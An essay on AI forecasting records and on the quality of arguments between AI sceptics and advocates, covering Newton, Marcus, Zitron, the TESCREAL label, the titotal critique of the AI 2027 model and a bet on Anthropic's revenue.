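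In some earlier years, forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak signs that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. He was mostly wrong about radiologists, but less wrong about what computers could do with a scan. According to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton explained that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only read scans and never talked to anyone. Townhall takes his error as a reason to distrust people who want to regulate AI, but one forecast is weak support for that conclusion.

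A single forecast can also overestimate progress in one respect and underestimate it in another. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Yet overall progress has been only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports a revised forecast of superintelligence around 2034.

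Because the records are mixed, people can easily pick the part that suits them. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, says that forecasts of imminent AGI were far off, and quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the predictions of people who fear AI wrong "nearly without exception". That doesn't fit the results in mathematics and programming. Marcus himself dismissed a July 2025 prediction by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "pure fantasy", but it turned out to be right about mathematics. Mock's main example, however, is political. Mock says people who warned about AI didn't foresee how the American government would treat the companies building it, and Todd's scores don't address that complaint.

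A forecasting record also can't show who discussed the subject well. If members of the movement's mailing lists shouted down experts, as jimf complained, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't excuse that behavior.

### What people still disagree about

AI's recent successes haven't settled when it will do nearly all intellectual work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029.

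Both men know what AI has done in mathematics, so ignorance of it can't explain their difference. Part of the difference may come from what each was predicting. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* compares researchers' answers to two similar questions. In 2023 they gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and an even chance that machines would be able to do every job by 2116. Taken literally, that makes little sense, since a job is made up of tasks. Anyone who compares one forecaster's date for all tasks with another's date for all jobs could mistake a difference in wording for bias.

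People also disagree about what AI's new abilities will change. In November 2026, Hanania wrote in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that those who predicted rapid improvement had clearly been correct, but asked where the growth and job losses were. An advocate can reply that these effects take time, as they usually do with new technologies. That may be true, but an advocate who keeps giving this answer should say how much time, because otherwise no result could count against it.

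Some of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the specialists gave this a 9% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1%.

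## Are the charges against sceptics and advocates alike?

The charges are alike in form, and there is usually little evidence for them on either side. Since 2024 journalists and bloggers have accused sceptics of comforting themselves with AI's failures, and sceptics have accused advocates of greed, faith and holding ideas with disreputable origins. Most of these writers also make arguments that readers can check without knowing anyone's motives. The clearest difference is that AI companies have far more money at stake than sceptics do, and they also keep much of the relevant evidence private.

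### Newton's two camps

On 5 December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer. He had just attended a conference in Berkeley about AI's future and noticed an "enormous disconnect" between two groups of critics. Outsiders posting on social networks and in newsletters held that "AI is fake and sucks", while people who built or studied AI held that it was "real and dangerous". Newton agreed with the second group.

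Newton used "real" to mean that generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, was a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. Technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the next year, and Newton thought such companies were usually right, despite their mistakes about clean energy and cryptocurrency. He also listed ten things AI had done in 2024, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. The number of users was good evidence of an industry. The spending was weaker evidence, because companies that copy one another can all make the same mistake. Neither the number of users nor the spending showed that superintelligence was close.

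Newton then set out the sceptics' case that language models predict text without understanding it, that making them bigger has begun to bring smaller gains, that these limits are permanent, and that investors will therefore probably never get their money back. He associated this view with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had published problems that the models GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong but GPT-4 later got right. Marcus told him that companies had trained newer models on the published examples and that the models often failed on slight variations. Anyone could test this by writing new variations.

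Up to this point, Newton had mostly discussed what sceptics say. He began to address why they say it when he called them "hyper-fixated" on what AI can't do and "weirdly uninterested" in what it can. A reader could still check that claim by counting the examples in their articles. He ended by predicting their reaction to a new $200-a-month version of ChatGPT. He feared that they would see only a desperate company and keep taking "a kind of phony comfort" in the idea that AI would soon disappear, but he quoted nobody who had taken comfort in that idea.

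Newton accused sceptics of misjudging AI, not of misjudging the people who expect a lot from it. Even if he was right, the computer scientist with the 2% estimate might have read her group's publications fairly.

### The sceptics reply

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus agreed with Newton about a good deal, writing that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns would be reason to start preparing immediately. He mainly objected that Newton had offered a false choice, because a stupid AI can also be dangerous if someone uses it to spread propaganda or aim weapons.

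Marcus also denied believing that superintelligence might never arrive, a view Newton had associated with him. He expected AGI eventually, but not soon and not just from bigger language models. Newton's essay does say further down that Marcus believes powerful AI will arrive. Newton also admitted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but added that his arguments were useful to people who did. Marcus compared this to blaming Taylor Swift for any murderers who like her music.

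On the charge that scepticism is comforting, Marcus said that it had brought him ridicule from the heads of AI companies and hate mail from their followers. He added that sceptics spend much of their time documenting AI's risks, which is not comforting. This is a good answer for himself, but it applies less to his readers, who get no hate mail and may find it reassuring to hear that the technology will fail.

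Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University who generally admires Newton's reporting, gave the best reply to the two camps. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he describes two ways a technology can go wrong. It can work as intended and have unexpected results once it is widely used, or it can spread through important institutions without working properly. His example of the second is ShotSpotter, a system that police departments bought to locate gunfire. In 2012 reporters worried about its effect on privacy, but a 2024 audit found that it was wasting New York officers' time. Someone who says that AI doesn't work well enough to replace a lawyer may be warning about this kind of failure, and that isn't the same as calling AI fake.

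Karpf also asked whose wrong predictions people should forgive. He thought Newton forgave optimists because they were trying to build something, whereas he himself was harder on predictions that had more power behind them. Power is a good reason to check a forecast, since a mistake will do more harm, but it doesn't make the forecast less likely to be true. Karpf ended with a diagnosis of his own, that Newton's "affinity still lies with the optimists and the builders" and that this had influenced how he understood the critics.

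Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, objected that Newton had described almost no one. Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* distinguishes at least nine kinds of sceptic, including cognitive scientists who think AGI is achievable by other methods, teachers who fear that students will use AI to avoid thinking, writers worried about art, and Princeton researchers who like AI but think talk of extinction is overdone. Riley puts Marcus in a category of his own. He thought only one group, which he called neo-Luddites, came close to "fake and sucks". It includes the writer Ed Zitron and the website Pivot to AI, the only names Newton gave when Riley asked him for sceptics besides Marcus. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Riley listed among the technical sceptics, wrote that this "sounds right to me" (Willison (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*).

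Riley's list counts against any single theory of why people doubt AI. A novelist's reasons for disliking AI are unlikely to explain why a cognitive scientist thinks language models generalise badly.

Two other critics said more about Newton himself. Edward Ongweso Jr., in an essay excerpted in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (2024), argued that Newton's framework ignored finances, harms and technical detail in favour of "press releases and product launches". Paris Marx, in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, objected that many of the stories on Newton's list didn't support what he said about them, which readers can check link by link. Marx also said that Newton wanted to believe AI was changing the world and had collected stories that confirmed it, and recalled that Newton regretted having kept an open mind about cryptocurrency.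 That past mistake is a fair reason to check Newton's list, but it doesn't show that anything on it is false.

Newton answered in a post for paying subscribers. According to Karpf, he still thought his framing was fair and that the sceptics were kidding themselves. Marx says Newton pointed to his own reporting on deepfakes to show that he knew about AI's harms. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus says Newton accused sceptics of intellectual dishonesty, and accuses him of the same. Marcus also lists failures he had predicted, admits one mistake, and calls journalists like Newton "fan boys".

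Marcus was partly right about the technology. He had told Newton that if generative AI improved, it would probably be because developers added something besides data and computing power, and new training methods did later bring large gains. But he also counted mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that no one had robustly solved, and AI's results in mathematics since then have made that judgement out of date.

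### Piper and Luu on Zitron

Ed Zitron fits Newton's description better than Marcus does. In the summer of 2024 he wrote that generative AI was "peaking, if it hasn't already peaked" and could not do much more than it already did. Kelsey Piper compares his earlier and later articles in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, published in The Argument in spring 2026. She thinks his case was plausible in 2024, when businesses told investors that AI had made no difference to their revenue. By the time she wrote, the price of GPT-4's level of ability had fallen to about a thousandth of its earlier level, and about 30% of Fortune 500 companies had contracts with a leading AI start-up.

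Most of Piper's article answers particular claims. Zitron found people who used $1,000 to $2,000 worth of computing in a week on a $200-a-month subscription, and concluded that OpenAI didn't have a real business. Piper replies that an all-you-can-eat restaurant can lose money on its hungriest customers and still make a profit. Zitron also complained both that companies were building too many data centres and that they were failing to build them. Piper points out that the second problem would reduce the first.

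Her most interesting objection is that Zitron's accusations support one another. Once he decides that OpenAI's revenue figures are fraudulent, he can dismiss any plan based on them as make-believe, and anyone who takes them seriously looks complicit. This resembles the double counting described earlier.

Piper doesn't conclude from Zitron's bad arguments that the companies are sound investments. She cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that OpenAI earned money running GPT-5 but not enough to cover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. A sceptic could build a good case on that, but Zitron can't because he rejects the figures. Jon Bateman drew a related distinction in his interview with Zitron, Carnegie Endowment's *AI's biggest skeptic sees a bubble*, when he asked whether someone has to think the technology is bad to believe that AI is a financial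 bubble. They clearly don't, since railways were useful and still ruined many investors.

She goes beyond the evidence when she says that pretending AI's uses are a mystery is "just lying to your audience". Zitron wrote that he had looked hard for businesses doing real work with Anthropic's model Claude and hadn't found any. He may have looked in the wrong places, but lying means saying something you know is false, and nothing she quotes shows that he knew. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* agrees with most of her criticism but says Zitron's thinking is closer to a conspiracy theorist's than a sceptic's.

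The programmer Dan Luu compares Zitron's predictions with results more systematically in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu begins by disclosing some index funds, a few investments in young companies and a failed interview at an AI lab. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Luu also quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who checked a spreadsheet that Zitron had used to question Anthropic's reported revenue. The spreadsheet counted ten days in March twice and treated two months as one. Once Lee corrected these errors, Anthropic's figures were consistent.

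Luu applies the same test to advocates. Kurzweil's admirers say 86% of his predictions came true, but Luu checked the same predictions and got 7%. He also rates Zitron's reasoning as no worse than Kurzweil's. This makes it harder to dismiss the audit as an attack on sceptics. Luu also suspects that Zitron relies on readers losing attention when they see numbers, which is a guess about Zitron's intentions.

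### A review of *The AI Con*

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that AI is mostly useless and very harmful. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it in *"The AI Con" Con*. Bender and Hanna say that "general intelligence" has no accepted definition, and the reviewer responds by imagining a murder suspect who tells a judge that nobody agrees on the definition of murder. One section of the book is titled "AI Is Always People", and the reviewer objects that human supervision of some self-driving cars shows only that AI is sometimes people. Bender and Hanna also admit that they don't use the technology they discuss, which is a good reason to check their descriptions of it.

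One of the review's objections is weaker. The blogger asks how AI can be replacing writers if its writing is useless. Karpf's second kind of failure is one possible answer, since an employer may accept bad articles because they are cheap.

The blogger also calls the book a "desperate and error-filled attempt" to rescue a thesis that evidence has disproved. "Error-filled" sums up the review's arguments, but "desperate" describes Bender and Hanna's state of mind, for which the review offers no separate evidence. In all these disputes, one can set aside the explanations of the person and see how much of the criticism remains.

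| Writer and target | Answer to a claim | Explanation of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Newton on sceptics | GPT-4 solved the problems that earlier models had failed. | They take comfort in expecting AI to disappear. |
| Marx on Newton | Several linked stories don't show what he says. | He wants to believe in AI. |
| Piper on Zitron | A few costly users don't make a business unprofitable. | He is lying to his audience. |
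| Luu on Zitron | Meta's revenue grew. | He counts on readers not to think about his numbers. |
| Bentham's Bulldog on Bender and Hanna | Things can exist without an agreed definition. | They are desperate to save their thesis. |

Every answer in the middle column is just as good without the explanation beside it.

### Faith, business and TESCREAL

Critics diagnose advocates in much the same way. Many have followed Carrico in comparing futurists with believers. Marx calls AGI a science-fiction dream and says that accepting it reveals "a desire to place fantasy, if not faith, above reality". An advocate could similarly say that doubting AGI reveals a desire to place comfort above reality.

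The most ambitious diagnosis is by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the word TESCREAL in 2023. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. The first four are mostly about humanity transcending its present limits. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, that discriminatory attitudes survive among the people building it, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting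 humanity" helps them avoid accountability.

This combines a claim about history with claims about the present. If a company's systems harm marginalised people or concentrate power, researchers can show that by studying the systems, and the harm is equally bad if the founders have never heard of eugenics. The historical claim can help explain why some people want AGI, but it isn't evidence about whether they can build it. Bender and Hanna also trace longtermism to eugenics, and Bentham's Bulldog makes the similar point that an idea is no worse for having come from a eugenicist.

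Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. We can infer little about any one person from it. A summary by Globaia notes that people associated with these ideologies don't all hold every view described, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. The label also covers both people who want to build AI as fast as possible and people who fear that it will kill everyone. Torres regards the two groups' visions of the future as "more or less identical", but they disagree completely about what to do next. Newton's critics had made the same objection to his grouping sceptics together.

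### Scepticism as a condition to treat

The advocates' counterpart to TESCREAL is the older phrase "AI risk denier", which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy began using in 2015. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys people who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous and compares them with people who deny climate change. These sceptics doubt the danger, so some of them may still expect human-level AI soon.

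He divides sceptics into people with no training in AI, experts on the wrong part of it, professional sceptics, people who haven't read the literature or know only weak versions of the arguments, and people with a conflict of interest. He calls them "very smart, ethical human beings", but his categories leave few people whose doubts would count. He compares an AI researcher who comments on safety to a cement expert who comments on where to put a building's emergency exits. In effect, only safety researchers are qualified, and people who think AI is safe rarely choose that career.

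The comparison with climate change has the same weakness. Yampolskiy defines denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, but he mainly cites the consensus of the AI safety community. Climate scientists can measure temperatures, but he admits that nobody can yet test superintelligent AI. He therefore reserves "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing systems and calls doubt about future ones "skepticism".

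The survey also contains plenty of rebuttal. Yampolskiy argues that even if superintelligence is centuries away, as some people say, making it safe might take longer still. He also replies to those who trust that no accident will happen that someone could build a dangerous AI on purpose. However Yampolskiy classifies sceptics, they have to answer both points.

But Yampolskiy also proposes ways to reduce scepticism, at least among AI researchers, which makes sense only if the sceptics are wrong. A follow-up, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), makes this assumption explicit by classifying doubts "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) complains that the word "denialism" smears thoughtful critics as mentally disordered. Yampolskiy, meanwhile, collects dozens of insults aimed at people who worry about AI, including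 "paranoid", "megalomaniacal" and "crypto-religious".

### Money

Zitron's case shows how hard it is to infer a bias from an interest. He has a reason to be kinder to the industry because he runs a public relations firm whose clients are mostly technology companies, some of them in AI, as Longreads (2025) noted when recommending a profile of him by Craggs (2026), *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron*. But he also has a popular newsletter and a podcast that has reached Spotify's top 20 for technology, according to Roush (2025), in *The growing Ed Zitron media empire*, which gives him a reason to be harsher. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, he says that he owns no shares and has no bets against any, and he advises readers who dismiss his work because it makes them feel "icky" to get a therapist.

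On the other side, Karpf argues that bold forecasts help companies raise money they never have to return. If Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, doesn't "solve all of physics", investors can't ask for a refund. But critics and advocates disagree about what this financial interest makes companies say. According to Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics*, wealthy insiders often spread fears that AI will kill everyone, which exaggerates what AI can do and distracts people from its present harms. Yampolskiy thinks money makes developers play down the danger, as tobacco companies did. If the same interest can explain both a warning and a reassurance, a reader can't use it to decide which one to doubt.

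Still, the charge has more force against companies than against sceptics, because companies have much more to gain and outsiders often have to take their word for how much they earn or what an unreleased model can do. Piper mentions one safeguard, that OpenAI would be committing a crime if it had invented its $2 billion of monthly revenue. Zitron works mostly from public figures, so Lee could find the errors in his spreadsheet without needing to know what Zitron earned. The charge also doesn't apply to every advocate, since many have no more money in AI than anyone else with a pension.

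### Professional standing

Someone who has defended a view for decades may be embarrassed to give it up. Marcus has criticised neural networks in public since 1992, and Newton says Marcus emailed him to complain about not being cited for his earlier predictions. But safety researchers would also lose standing if AI turned out to be harmless, and Kurzweil's reputation depends on his forecasts. The evidence of bias on both sides is a long career and some pride, which one would also expect of someone who had been right all along.

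Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks crisp, provocative opinions attract followers until they become a personal brand that the writer can't change. This would apply to anyone with a large audience, and one can look for signs of it. Marcus admitted that AI had beaten the language tests called Winograd schemas sooner than he expected. By Luu's account, Zitron has conceded limited improvement in AI but keeps predicting that progress will stop.

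### Group loyalty

Newton formed his view of the critics at a conference where, he says, he didn't hear anyone argue for faster development, so he may not have heard the best case against him. Marcus also relied on his own side. To show that he wasn't alone in disliking the essay, he quoted Zitron, Ongweso, Riley and the researcher Abeba Birhane, and cited a proverb that if three people tell you that you are drunk, you should lie down. He had named Zitron and Birhane as fellow sceptics in his first reply, and Riley calls him a friend. Karpf's disapproval was better evidence, because Karpf usually likes Newton's work.

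Belonging to a group is little evidence of bias unless it changes what someone is willing to say. Piper pays for Claude and finds it useful, but still describes the people running AI companies as not very trustworthy. Even if Newton's critics were merely loyal to one another, Riley's list of sceptics would still show that there are more than two camps.

### Emotional comfort

Each side accuses the other of believing what comforts it, and of all the charges this one has the least evidence. Newton wrote that scepticism about AI is comforting, and the title of Piper (2025), *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, uses "cope", slang for what people tell themselves to avoid facing something unpleasant. Critics say that advocates hope AI will save them from death, but the one direct test, described in the previous section, found no sign that people predict AI will arrive just before they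 die.

Each side could also use its opponents' explanation against them. Believing that AI will fail is comforting to someone who fears for their job and disappointing to someone who is ill and hopes for a cure. To show that people hold this belief because it comforts them, Newton would need to compare people with the same evidence and different hopes. His point about the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 doesn't depend on why people hold the belief.

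### Threatened expertise

Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that superintelligence could threaten people's self-worth, so some may reject information about it even if it is true. This is plausible for a translator or an illustrator, but Baum offers it only as a possibility. It should also apply to programmers, since Piper says AI is mostly useful for coding. Yet many of AI's keenest users are programmers. A good test would be whether people underrate AI more in their own profession than in others. A teacher who showed this bias could still be right that students learn less when a chatbot writes their essays.

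Advocates face the reverse charge, that relying on AI has already damaged their expertise. Glyph, in *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, worries that some previously thoughtful writers have become worse at critical thinking after months of heavy AI use. Glyph admits that this is only a correlation and perhaps "a little 'ad hominem'", and also admits finding no compelling evidence to refute these writers' practical case for using AI.

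## What standards should criticism from either side meet?

Critics and advocates could avoid many of these quarrels by following a few rules when they criticise each other. Seven seem worth having:

1. State your own probability and date for human-level AI.
2. Say which of your criticisms depend on that estimate.
3. Assess an argument on its own assumptions before you reject them.
4. Describe opponents in terms they would accept.
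5. Check your allies' work as hard as your opponents'.
6. Name what would change your mind.
7. Raise motives only after answering the argument, and only with evidence.

These seven standards can help readers decide how far to trust a critic when they can't check everything themselves. Readers can't use them to determine whether an objection is correct, because someone can break all seven and still be right.

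### Estimates and assumptions

If the computer scientist writes "2% within 20 years" at the top of her review, readers know which parts to check first. They also learn how much she and the group disagree, since one person who calls human-level AI unlikely may mean 2% and another 30%. A drawback is that some people will stop reading there. A stronger objection is that many critics have no estimate, and a number they invent may look more considered than it is. They can give a range or say that they have no view, which is also useful to know. A critic who only corrects an arithmetic error doesn't need to say when AI will arrive.

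She should then say which of her criticisms depend on her 2% estimate. Her complaint about the group's survey doesn't, but a complaint that its donors are wasting their money does. Saying so makes a review less dramatic, because the harshest criticism often depends most on the estimate. She only has to say whether each criticism would still hold if human-level AI arrived in ten years. People are bad at knowing what influenced them, so she may be wrong about where her complaint came from, but she can still answer that question, and so can readers.

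A critic who first grants the group's assumptions, as in the earlier example of a race to build AI by 2035, can check whether its conclusions follow from them. This takes time and can make a far-fetched idea look respectable. Carrico might have objected that the assumptions were the whole problem. A critic who thinks so can limit this check to a paragraph and spend the rest of the review on the assumptions, but that paragraph may be the only part that persuades readers who accept them.

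### Opponents and allies

The group should be able to recognise its own argument in her review. Otherwise she may be refuting a view that nobody holds, as Newton's critics said he had done. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this, the "ideological Turing test", in 2011, after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservatives' views but not the reverse. People write as if they held the opposing view, and those who do hold it try to spot the impostors.

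The computer scientist could take the test by writing a page arguing that human-level AI is near. The group would then try to pick it out from pages by its own members. If she passed, the group would have good reason to think she understood its case. But if people who passed such tests were fairer to their opponents, that wouldn't show that practising for the test makes people fairer, because fair-minded people may just be better at it. The forecasters who argued about AI for two months also found that understanding doesn't always bring agreement.

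An easier method is to show opponents a draft, although they may press for a kinder one. Some groups would also reject any accurate description of themselves, so the rule should cover what opponents believe and why, but not the critic's verdict.

Treating allies and opponents alike is harder, because most people think they already do. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with about 150 people, one on evidence about social issues and the other on impressions of people's personalities. In the first, the researchers told some students who were reading studies of the death penalty to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This reduced bias more than telling students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, perhaps because it gave them something definite to do.

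Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a similar method reduces anchoring in experts, the tendency of a suggested number to pull people's estimates towards it. The number had less influence on experts who listed reasons it was inappropriate. Neither study was about AI, and the method can backfire on people who try too hard. Still, the computer scientist could ask herself whether she would have objected to the group's survey if it had put human-level AI in 2150. The group member could ask himself whether he would accept a rising curve as evidence if it were about fusion power.

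Checking allies takes time and may annoy them. Spending equal effort on both sides also isn't always sensible, since a surprising claim deserves more checking than a familiar one. A critic can therefore examine opponents more closely, as long as she doesn't then compare how many mistakes she found on each side.

### Changing one's mind and questioning motives

Utilitarian's list of milestones, from the 2007 exchange on Amor Mundi, is a good example of naming in advance what would justify taking AI more seriously. Such a list makes later achievements harder to dismiss. It can also embarrass its author, and a milestone can turn out to mean less than expected. Some people once thought that beating everyone at chess would require general intelligence, but it didn't. People may reasonably revise a list after a discovery like that, but they should admit they are doing so.

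As an exception to the rule about motives, critics should report an author's financial interests at the start. Readers who can't check an argument need to know if its author owns shares in an AI company or sells a newsletter attacking one. But critics should claim that the interest distorted the author's judgement only after showing that the judgement was wrong, because they can't establish the distortion otherwise. This means they sometimes have to leave out a suspicion that is true.

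### titotal and the authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* supports its scenario with a model of when an AI company would build a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which examines the model's assumptions and its roughly 300 lines of code.

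The simpler version of the model relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimates how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time, judged by how long the task would take a person. The forecasters started at 15 minutes and assumed that this length would double in 4.5 months. They gave a weight of about 45% to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and even infinitely many of them add up to a finite time:

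4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, AI can therefore do tasks of any length within four years, no matter what it can do now. titotal reports that when a Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date was still in 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that someone who starts with a much shorter task should also start with a slower doubling time, because the project expects doubling to get easier as AI becomes more capable. This is a reasonable defence of the idea behind the curve. It also shows how much the forecast depended on that idea, and the project admits that its original arguments for it were underdeveloped.

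titotal found a clearer mistake by running the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, but one of the forecasters had put the gain at 3–30%. The cause was an error in the code. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of the two speeds, which is about 3.06. The forecaster Eli Lifland had meant to take the mean of the gains alone, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives about 1.87. The published model therefore made AI speed up its own development too early.

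| titotal's objection | The authors' answer |
|---|---|
| The speed-up formula gives implausible results for the past. | Conceded. Correcting it moves the median date back by nine months. |
| A graph that they shared widely didn't come from the model. | Conceded, with an apology, but they say that the graph understated their case. |
| They fitted a curve to scores on an AI research test, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters chose. | They agree that this part had little point and wasn't fully clear, but deny misrepresenting it. |
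| They gave too much weight to growth with ever-shorter doubling times. | Disputed. They now think they gave it too little. |
| The model is bad, and people shouldn't base life decisions on it. | Disputed. They think a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. |

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After all the corrections, the median date in the simpler model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. titotal also made a mistake. He thought the model's authors had left an estimate out of their write-up and accused them of a falsehood, then found the estimate in a table and apologised.

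### Did titotal's doubts matter?

titotal's doubts may have affected what he looked for. He says he was at first happy to dismiss the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, and read the code only because the scenario kept spreading. But the error in the code existed regardless of his views, and people who expected AI much sooner than he did confirmed it. He used the forecasters' own best guesses, and Lifland checked a draft for factual errors. An advocate would have been foolish to ignore him just because he was a doubter.

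Doubters may be less likely to notice mistakes that make a forecast's dates too late. The authors mention another well-known model in which correcting an error moved the median date from about 2040 to about 2030. Fixing the error that titotal found also made the curve with ever-shorter doubling times fit the past much better, which weakened one of his own objections. The authors admit that this was partly luck.

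titotal's views on AI matter more to his advice. He drew six curves that could arguably fit METR's data, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never. He endorsed none of them and declined to offer a forecast, saying precise dates would encourage overconfidence. His argument is a fair reason to distrust the model's date, but someone who has to choose a career still doesn't know what to assume instead. The *AI 2027* team liked the section with the six curves and said it would have suited their own blog.

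One can also accept the technical criticism and reject the advice. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, praises the critique and shares his suspicion of the curve, but defends using imperfect models to make decisions. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi was grateful for the substance but objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title. A commenter on Zvi's post who disclosed having worked on *AI 2027* thought nothing in the scenario was as crude as that. Critics are entitled to harsh verdicts, but many people see only the title, so "bad" was a poor choice for a critique whose strength was its detail.

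The authors have since moved their dates earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of them, changed his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines. Even if these forecasts prove correct, the 2025 model still contained the error.

### A bet on Anthropic's revenue

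A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2026 announced that the tables had turned on AI sceptics. Its author thought that AI companies' revenue was the most direct evidence that AI would become a large part of the economy within a decade, because interpreting what customers pay takes little theory. A sceptic replied in the comments that the revenue was also compatible with a bubble, or with useful products that would never lead to human-level AI. The sceptic added that a trend is no guide to the future unless someone can explain what causes it and why the cause will last.

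To show where extrapolation leads, the sceptic took the 300-fold rise in Anthropic's yearly revenue rate, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026. Two more such rises would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, about 24 times what the whole world now produces in a year. The sceptic also wrote that Jersey Mike's, a sandwich chain whose $4.2 billion of revenue had been growing by 15% a year, would reach $36.7 trillion in 30 years at that rate. That figure is more than 100 times too high. The correct one is about $280 billion, and reaching $36.7 trillion would take about 65 years. The general point still holds, since no company can outgrow the world economy, but growth that can't continue for six years may still continue for one.

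The advocates' best reply was that they weren't extrapolating forever. One thought that language models earning $10 trillion a year or more, while still improving quickly, would be a strong sign of human-level AI or something close to it. Another thought that $1 trillion to $3 trillion with strong growth would be fairly strong evidence. The sceptic could still ask why revenue should get that far, but both advocates had said what they would count as evidence. They would not have accepted the sceptic's description of unexplained extrapolation as mysticism.

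The sceptic offered to bet $20, for a charity of the winner's choice, that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. The sceptic would also bet that it wouldn't reach $125 billion by the end of 2026. The sceptic later offered to bet $20 that Anthropic's revenue in the first or second quarter of 2027 would be significantly less than the $70 billion to $80 billion that the trend implied.

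The sceptic's starting figure matches Outlook Business' *Anthropic Revenue Explodes to $30Bn as Enterprise Demand for Claude Triples* (2026), which reported a revenue run rate of $30 billion in April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* put it at about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion on 31 October, a 14% increase in a month. On 4 December, finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026) still gave the October figure as the latest.

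| Target | What Anthropic needs to reach it |
|---|---|
| Run rate of $125 billion by the end of 2026 | Growth of 24% a month in November and December |
| Run rate of $200 billion on 1 June 2027 | Growth of just under 14% a month for seven months |
| Revenue of $70 billion in the second quarter of 2027 | Growth of 60% a quarter for three quarters |

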